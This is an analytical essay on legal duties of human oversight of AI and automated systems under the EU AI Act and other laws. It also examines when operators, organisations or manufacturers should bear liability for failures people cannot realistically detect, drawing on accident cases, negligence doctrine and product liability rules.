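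Article 14 mentions detection only once, where it says overseers must be able to monitor the system, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". It doesn't specify what share of failures they should catch or how many false alarms are acceptable, and the provider has to enable this monitoring only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could therefore claim to comply whether its customers catch 40 per cent of errors or 90 per cent.

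Under Article 14(3), the provider of a tool that screens job applications could make it display a random sample of rejected applicants, or could write in the manual that a competent person should check every result. The manual instruction would take the provider almost no effort, but the deployer may find it impossible. But the article requires measures that suit the risk and are appropriate for the deployer to carry out, so a regulator could object to an instruction that nobody can follow.

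The clause on automation bias has a similar weakness. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat the clause as a duty to put a notice in the instructions. They argue that it should require measures that reduce the bias, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. They also point out that the clause addresses providers, although deployers control many causes of the bias, such as workload. They think it plausible that Article 26 obliges deployers to raise awareness too. Awareness and training do not reliably prevent automation bias, so a notice alone would achieve very little.

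A provider could also overcorrect and design a system that people distrust. Overseers would then reject more good recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the people those recommendations would have helped.

The two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. As with two readers of a mammogram, the second check removes fewer errors if the same lookalikes fool both people, and requiring both to agree also rejects some true matches. EU or national law can drop the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers two checks disproportionate, though a false match probably does the most harm in these fields.

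### Monitoring by the provider's instructions

Deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider largely decides what deployers have to look for. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and describe the oversight measures. A deployer can use the accuracy figure to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to identify which outputs are wrong.

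The deployer's next duties depend on what it knows. If it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the regulator and the provider or distributor without undue delay. This resembles constructive knowledge, because the reason may be in files that nobody at the deployer has read. But the duty to report a serious incident starts only when the deployer has "identified" one. Serious incidents include deaths and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory shortlisting could qualify. An employer that never compares how often the tool selects men and women is unlikely to identify such an incident. Regulators should treat that failure to check as a breach of the monitoring duty, because otherwise deployers that check less will have fewer incidents to report.

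Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law, even when the system is a credit-scoring tool.

Article 26 does not limit an overseer's workload or hours, and it leaves deployers free to organise their staff. But in a paper on automated decisions, the EU's data protection supervisor recommends that organisations provide enough time for review and fair working conditions (EDPS, 2025). The paper also lists overseers' ability to do the task as one of the assumptions organisations make about oversight. Graders in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted a clear account of their responsibilities and of how the AI reached its marks. They found it more rewarding to concentrate on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses than to check everything. A deployer can organise the work that way if the provider tells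 it what those weaknesses are.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU had planned to apply these duties to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late.

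Many systems will remain exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will cover systems on the market before the deadline only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Cooley adds that a provider can keep selling units of the same model if the design stays materially the same. An employer could therefore buy a screening tool in 2028 that was not designed to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

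The amendments didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but two other changes affect detection. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require trained overseers for high-risk systems, but that requirement doesn't take effect until December 2027, while the weaker Article 4 duty is already in force.

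The second change helps deployers who want to look for discrimination. An employer can't compare how a tool treats ethnic groups unless it knows applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers, with safeguards, where using the data is strictly necessary. It expressly imposes no obligation on deployers to look for bias.

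### Standards and guidance

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a harmonised standard on human oversight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that follows a harmonised standard can benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. In October 2025 the two bodies asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)).

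The oversight standard will probably miss that date. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on how quickly an overseer needs to react, on overload, on testing for automation bias, and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

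These topics fit the evidence from other fields well. A provider that must state a reaction time can compare it with how fast people respond in experiments, and one that admits nobody can intervene in time has a reason to add automatic limits. But the standard covers requirements for the system itself, which are the provider's responsibility, so it will affect a deployer's monitoring mainly through the instructions. A separate international draft, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), offers general guidance on overseeing AI systems.

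The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems are high-risk, but guidance on what providers and deployers of those systems must do is still to come, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a company can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve each output. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published its own guide to human oversight for use until the standards are ready.

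### A recruiter and an AI shortlist

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job, half from men and half from women. An AI tool shortlists ten men and eight women, and a recruiter checks those 18 before inviting them to interview. The tool is high-risk because the Act's list includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates.

| Failure | Who could notice it | What they would need |
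|---|---|---|
| A shortlisted applicant lacks a licence the job requires | The recruiter | The application and a few minutes |
| The tool can't read two-column CVs and rejects them | The recruiter | A sample of rejected applications |
| The tool selects women less often than men | An analyst at a large employer, or the provider | Results from many vacancies |
| An update makes the tool penalise career breaks | The provider | Both versions of the software |
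| The tool rejects somebody who would have been excellent | Nobody, in most cases | Evidence of how rejected applicants would have performed |

The recruiter can catch mistakes in the shortlist, but the tool does most of its harm to applicants who are not on it. If it has wrongly rejected 19 of the other 382 applicants because of their CVs' layout, she will not discover this by reading the shortlist. Reading 20 rejected applications at random would give her about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 19, and she could easily recognise a strong CV with a score near zero as an error.

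A shortlist of ten men and eight women looks unremarkable. But if the tool goes on selecting 5 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women, women's selection rate is only 80 per cent of men's. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that difference from luck, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an analyst needs about *n* applicants of each sex, where

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

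*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates and *p̄* is their average. The answer is about 6,700 men and 6,700 women, or 34 vacancies of this size. Even a recruiter who handled all 34 could not see the pattern by reviewing about 600 shortlisted people one at a time.

A company with four such vacancies a year would need more than eight years of records, while the Act's minimum of six months would cover two vacancies. The provider could reach the total within months by pooling results from 50 such customers, if they shared them. Even then, the difference might have an innocent explanation, such as unequal qualifications. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition, so the analyst would have a reason to investigate but could not conclude from the figures alone that discrimination had occurred.

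Only the provider can readily trace a change to an update, by running the same past applications through both versions. A deployer can do a cruder test by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name or in a career break, and checking whether the scores differ. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require thousands of real applicants.

Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight that fit this case well. In real-time oversight, somebody corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, somebody studies results in bulk and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. In compliance oversight, somebody enforces legal and contractual obligations. The EDPS paper describes the real-time stage as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. The recruiter could catch the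 missing licence at this stage, but not a small difference in selection rates, because none of the 34 approvals behind it would be wrong on its own.

Whether an employer must look for a difference in selection rates depends heavily on the system's instructions. Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not mention selection rates, and an ordinary private employer does not have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment that the Act requires of public bodies and some others. Deployers must, however, tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system. This takes little effort, and a rejected applicant who knows about the system is more likely to complain.

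### Ben Green's criticism

The most influential criticism of rules like these is Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without a human, others kept officials free to overrule the software, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argued that people cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and often overrule its good advice. Green also argued that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm because an official will check it, and then blame the official when it fails. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able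 to approve or reject that justification.

Defenders of human oversight reply partly that it has other purposes. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, identifies three in the literature: a person may correct errors and bias, be accountable where software can't be, and bring empathy and an understanding of individual circumstances. The article concludes that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice. The third is the most persuasive reply to Green, since a recruiter can learn that an applicant's career break was for cancer treatment even when the software doesn't collect that information. Accountability is a weaker reply, because Green specifically objects to holding officials accountable for errors they could not have caught.

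Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can create an illusion of control and may sometimes be impossible for humans to carry out. They propose treating it as one safety measure among several, spreading it across an organisation, and judging it by whether it reduces harm. This answers much of Green's first objection, which applies most strongly to one person reviewing one output at a time. But organisations then have to pay for analysts and records as well as a reviewer, and a rule that only mentions "human oversight" gives them little reason to do so.

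The AI Act addresses part of the second objection. Providers must meet separate requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, even if a human reviews the system's output. But the Act does not clearly require deployers to produce the evidence Green calls for, measured with real overseers, before they start using a system. Requiring that evidence would suit companies as well as governments. Requiring public approval makes sense for a welfare agency's algorithm, but it would be excessive to require it for every employer's screening tool.

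### Testing whether oversight works

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the checklist's results are unclear, because experiments are expensive but a checklist can't show whether an overseer notices errors. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company explains its choices only after something goes wrong.

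It is also hard to prove afterwards that oversight failed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that a single decision can rarely show that an overseer was biased, and that recreating the conditions in an experiment would probably cost too much. According to the paper, courts will probably rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and the logs. If the recruiter approved 18 applicants in 90 seconds, she spent an average of five seconds on each, which is strong evidence that she did not read their applications. A slow approval is much weaker evidence that she did read one, since she may have been doing something else.

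They also recommend that the harmonised standard refer to current research on automation bias. The draft's clause on testing for this bias is a step in that direction, and a provider could run such tests once for many customers. But the tests would have to use realistic workloads, since people who have ten minutes for each application in a test may have only one minute at work.

A deployer can test its own staff by planting applications with known errors over several months. If the recruiter catches 30 out of 50, her true detection rate is plausibly between about 46 and 72 per cent. A test of this size can expose an overseer who catches almost nothing, but it is too imprecise to certify that one meets a 60 per cent target. The deployer also needs to know her false-alarm rate. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat such tests. Repeating them after a major update, or when new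 people take over the job, would be a reasonable minimum.

### Britain, South Korea and Colorado

British data protection law instead uses human involvement to determine whether certain safeguards apply. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must tell the person affected and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards do not apply if somebody was meaningfully involved.

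The British approach is therefore more open to Green's objection than the EU's, because an organisation gains something by putting a person in the process. That gain depends on whether the person's involvement is "meaningful". Organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, but the law does not set a detection rate. How often a recruiter overrides the tool is poor evidence of her involvement, since one who never disagrees may simply have a good tool, and one who changes every tenth decision at random would look involved. Checking whether she catches errors planted in the tool's output would be better evidence.

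South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires businesses to arrange human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes medical, hiring and lending uses, and to keep a risk management plan and records. These duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, so a company that only uses someone else's tool may not be covered. The Act specifies much less than Article 14 of the EU AI Act about what supervisors must be able to do. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

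Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and, in 2025, postponed its start to June 2026. As passed, the law required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. They had to review each system for discrimination at least once a year and tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that it had discriminated. A person who received an adverse decision could appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The yearly review suits the recruiter's problem better than anything in Article 26, because it requires the organisation to look for a failure that no individual reviewer could see. A small employer would still have too few applicants in a year to find a modest difference, so it would also need the provider's pooled results.

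## Whether people can fairly be held to duties they cannot perform

It would be unfair to blame a recruiter for missing a pattern that appears only across 34 vacancies. A similar argument applies to anyone who has to catch failures that people usually miss:

1. Missing a failure is a fault only if a reasonably careful person in the same position would have caught it.
2. When a failure is rare, sets off no alert and leaves only seconds to act, most careful people would not catch it.
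3. So an operator who misses such a failure is not at fault.

This argument is based on the principle that nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do, which philosophers shorten to "ought implies can".

### What the law expects of a careful person

Under English law, people can be liable for negligence even if they did their best. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man had stacked hay near the edge of his land. People warned him repeatedly over five weeks that it might catch fire, but he said that "he would chance it". The hay ignited spontaneously, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. His lawyer argued that he had honestly followed his own judgement and should not be liable for lacking the highest intelligence. The court held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. Chief Justice Tindal thought a standard based on each person's own judgement would vary as much as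 the length of people's feet.

An objective standard doesn't excuse operators for being unusually bad at watching a machine. But it does support the argument from inability, which is that ordinary careful people would have missed the failure too, provided that courts base the standard on what careful people actually manage to do.

In Lecture III of *The Common Law* (1881), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes explained that the law holds a clumsy person to the ordinary standard of care because his accidents hurt his neighbours as much as anyone else's. Holmes made an exception for obvious defects that make a precaution impossible, so the law doesn't require a blind man to see. But a blind man must take his blindness into account when he decides what to do. If he drives a car into somebody, he is at fault for driving at all.

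People can be at fault for taking on a duty they know they can't perform, as when someone drives after a night without sleep. An employee who is told to supervise 50 drones alone has much less choice than that driver, and probably knows less than the employer about how well people perform such tasks. The employer is therefore more like the driver than the employee is.

An operator who chooses to be distracted is also at fault, as was the driver in Tempe, who could have put her phone away. But a negligence claimant usually has to prove that care would probably have prevented the harm. If attentive people would catch a certain failure three times in ten, someone who missed it while looking at a phone was careless but would probably have missed it anyway, so the claim could fail. Offences such as endangerment don't require this proof because they punish people for creating a risk, whether or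 not it causes harm.

Under strict liability, people may have to pay for harm even when they are not at fault. Holmes's examples include the owners of straying cattle and of reservoirs that burst. Keeping cattle or storing water is not wrong, but he suggested that the safest way to secure care may be to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken". This is a good reason to make companies pay for failures that nobody on duty could have caught, but not to make the person at the screen pay, since that person decides very little.

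### How often careful people would fail

Whether most careful people would miss a rare, silent and sudden failure is an empirical question. Employers can select operators who are better than average, although carmakers can't select their drivers. Selection clearly helps, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about mammograms much better than beginners did. But even they misjudged most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, and they had far more than a few seconds to decide.

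Training is another possible answer, but it can fail, as it did on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, so the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled and no longer produced enough lift. Pilots learn to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and Elish thinks this crew should have had enough knowledge and time to do so. The aircraft crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

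The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where they did more monitoring than flying by hand. The stall warning also misled them. When the nose was very high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to make things worse. Training would probably have helped most if it had included this failure as it appeared in the cockpit.

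Experiments can overstate how many failures people catch at work, as the laboratory test of the Boston radiologists did. They can also understate it, because mistakes in an experiment harm nobody and many participants have never used the system. A detection rate from an experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a particular operator should have succeeded, but there is little reason to think that silent failures become easy to catch at work.

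The larger problem is that few well-known accidents meet all three conditions. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had more than a day to notice the error, the crew watching the convoy in Uruzgan had three hours, and Knight Capital's staff received 97 emails that referred to an error. The argument applies much better to an attentive driver whose car suddenly swerves towards a barrier.

It is also unclear what a court should conclude if 40 per cent of careful people would have caught the failure. The court could avoid this problem by judging how careful the person was, not whether they caught the failure. Holmes expected courts gradually to replace the vague question of whether someone was careful with specific ones, such as which side of the road they drove on. For someone overseeing a machine, the court could ask whether they were awake, at their post and looking at the right display.

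If people cannot fairly be held to duties they cannot perform, an individual operator who could not have detected a failure as it happened should not be blamed for missing it. The operating organisation can still be held responsible, because it may have had months to add an alarm or a limit, or to decide not to use the system. British law will apply the principle to the user-in-charge of a self-driving car, who will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

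### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a person with limited control who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

Her main example besides Flight 447 is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. No instrument in the control room directly showed the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water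 and switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The operators had made serious mistakes, but the clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. The managers and the designers of the control room were also human, but Elish's point is that "human error" usually means an error by the operator.

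Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients six known massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so some technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. She suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. They could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already spent months on the cause. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

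Elish studies public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a handful of famous accidents can't show how often people in these jobs are blamed too much. She also accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to society. Juries sometimes look beyond the person nearest the machine, as in *Benavides*, where the jury found Tesla partly liable. Elish's concept is most useful for prompting people to ask who else had control, but it doesn't establish that the nearest person was innocent.

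### What the human is there to do

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers often put a person into an automated process without saying why. It identifies nine roles that such a person can fill, sometimes several at once.

| Role | What the person is there for | Does it depend on noticing failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | Yes |
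| Resilience | To take over or stop the system in an emergency | Yes, though an alarm can help |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | Not mainly |
| Dignitary | To treat the people affected as more than data | No |
| Accountability | To take legal or moral responsibility | No, but blame is unfair if they had no chance to notice |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risk | No |
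| Friction | To slow the process down | No |
| "Warm body" | To keep a job for a person | No |
| Interface | To help users deal with the system | No |

If lawmakers require a human operator so that people are treated with respect, the law shouldn't blame that operator for missing a software fault. Confusion about roles makes such blame likely, because the operator is still the obvious person to hold responsible when something else goes wrong.

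Even reviewers who catch most errors can still approve many when a system is nearly always wrong. Michigan used an automated system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved and 44 per cent when a human had reviewed them. If the reviewers saw the same mix of cases and kept every correct accusation, then out of every 100 they kept the 7 correct ones and about 5.5 of the 93 wrong ones, which means they caught about 94 per cent of the errors. The cases they actually reviewed may have differed.

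Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold a person responsible for a decision if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Someone without real influence over the outcome may be what Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who absorbs responsibility for it.

The captain of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, had the power to act but lacked the information he needed. He was using a new navigation system in manual mode because it was prone to errors, and he did not know that manual mode removed safeguards against transferring the steering by accident. The display showed which station was steering in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station had control. Ten sailors died in the collision. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars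 to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine together, including training and displays, rather than simply add a person to make up for the machine's weaknesses. This is close to Green's demand for evidence that oversight works. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly urges lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating" people for failures caused by technical design choices outside their control.

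### The cheapest preventer

Another approach places the duty on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, whom economists of law call the cheapest cost avoider. Courts can compare precautions using a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), which concerned whether a barge owner had to keep someone on board to watch the barge.

In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke away from a pier in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom of the barge. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The attendant had left 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

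Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of taking precautions (*B*). The owner is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

The court thought it fair to require an attendant during daylight working hours, because the harbour was busy, the days were short and wartime crews were in a hurry. It left open whether one had to be aboard at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The attendant's absence did not make the owner liable for the barge breaking loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored any protest he made about the ropes. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking, because the attendant could have prevented it by raising the alarm.

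Most precautions prevent only some accidents, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with the loss it would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's AI system fails 10 times a year and each failure costs $50,000. The company could hire a reviewer for $300,000 who catches 30 per cent of the failures in time, or spend $50,000 a year on an automatic limit that catches 80 per cent.

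| Precaution | Yearly cost | Failures prevented | Loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | $300,000 | 3 | $150,000 | $150,000 worse off |
| Automatic limit | $50,000 | 8 | $400,000 | $350,000 better off |
| Both, if the reviewer catches 30% of what the limit misses | $350,000 | 8.6 | $430,000 | $80,000 better off |

On these figures, a court should find the company negligent for having no limit, but not for having no reviewer. Once the limit is in place, even a perfect reviewer could save only another $100,000. The reviewer is worth hiring if each failure costs more than $100,000 without a limit, or more than $500,000 with one. Failures that can kill could easily cost that much. The table leaves out false alarms. If the limit blocked 1,000 good transactions a year at a cost of $100 each, its net benefit would fall to $250,000.

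The duty should then fall on whoever can install the limit. That may be the maker, if customers can't change the software, or the operating organisation, if it chooses the settings. Sometimes it is the individual. For example, drivers can keep themselves sober more easily than anyone else can.

One weakness of this approach is that the company usually holds the figures and has a reason to overstate the cost of precautions. Another is that it can seem to permit a company to let people die when saving them would cost too much. A court can reduce the second problem by putting a high value on life, and lawmakers can impose strict liability so that the company still pays for the accidents it decides not to prevent. Contractual limits on liability are a further obstacle. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* describes how these limits, together with gaps in negligence and product liability law,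 distance the organisations that create AI from the harm it causes. If a maker can pass the cost of failures to its customers, it has less reason to install a $50,000 limit that only it can add. Tschider proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

### The case for individual liability

Even so, abolishing individual liability would go too far. The threat of punishment can deter choices, such as driving drunk or approving prescriptions unread, but not a lapse that the person never notices. Against such lapses, a threat may work no better than Mackworth's appeals to his observers to pay more attention. If the law punishes only misses, people also have a reason to lower their criterion and report almost everything, which helps only if somebody can deal with the false alarms.

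Individual liability can also give employees a reason to refuse an impossible job. A nurse who may lose her licence has good grounds to object when a hospital asks her to watch 40 monitors. But fear of punishment can also lead people to hide near misses, so the organisation can't learn from them. A sensible compromise is to punish people for their choices and for covering up mistakes, while protecting those who promptly report an honest miss.

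Victims have a different interest in individual liability. A company can pay compensation, but a bereaved family may also want a person to explain what happened and admit what went wrong. The person on duty often can't do this well, because they may understand little of the system. A named senior manager who approved its use would usually know more and have had more power to prevent the accident. The American Market Access Rule already works partly this way, since chief executives must sign a certificate under it each year.

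Under vicarious liability, the employer usually pays any compensation, so the main burdens on individuals are criminal charges, professional discipline and damage to their reputation. These should require clearer personal fault than a claim for compensation does.

### The EU product liability rules

Manufacturers can often prevent harm at the lowest cost, and the EU is about to make it easier to hold them liable. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for the harm that defective products cause. It expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software outside commercial activity. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December.

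A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and any ability it has to keep learning. A driver-assistance system that leads ordinary drivers to stop watching the road could therefore be defective even if the manual tells them not to.

The directive also largely prevents makers from reducing their liability by blaming a human overseer. If a defect and someone else's mistake together injure a bystander, that mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the bystander. Suppose the bystander suffers €1 million in harm, and a court finds the maker 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent. Under a system that divides damages by fault, as in *Benavides*, the maker owes €330,000. Under the directive it owes the full €1 million, though national law may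 let it recover some of that from the driver. But if the driver is the one injured, the court may reduce or refuse the award because of the driver's own fault.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if a company refuses. Courts must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A breach of the AI Act's oversight requirements might count as breaking such a rule once those requirements apply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants can sometimes succeed by showing that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

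The rules let people claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive also generally gives no claim to a job applicant whom a tool wrongly rejects, or to the company in the invented example. They have to rely on contract, negligence or discrimination law.

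A second directive, on AI liability, was meant to help with some of these other claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, three years after proposing it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly prevents and punishes violations, and a fine doesn't compensate the victim. The new product rules already cover defective software that injures someone, so the phone charger comparison is also imperfect. A more serious gap is harm caused by AI during testing, before it reaches the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir,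 2026) identifies this gap as part of the renewed debate, and van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development.

Makers can also argue inability. A maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a maker can't rely on its own ignorance. The relevant period lasts as long as the maker controls the product, for example because it can update the software, so the maker has to keep up with new research.

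A self-driving car may kill a pedestrian because of a defect that nobody could have discovered, or because it makes a rare mistake despite being as safe as people are entitled to expect. If the operating organisation also took reasonable care, neither negligence law nor the directive compensates the pedestrian's family. Under Britain's rules for self-driving cars, the insurer would compensate them without proof that anyone should have noticed the failure.
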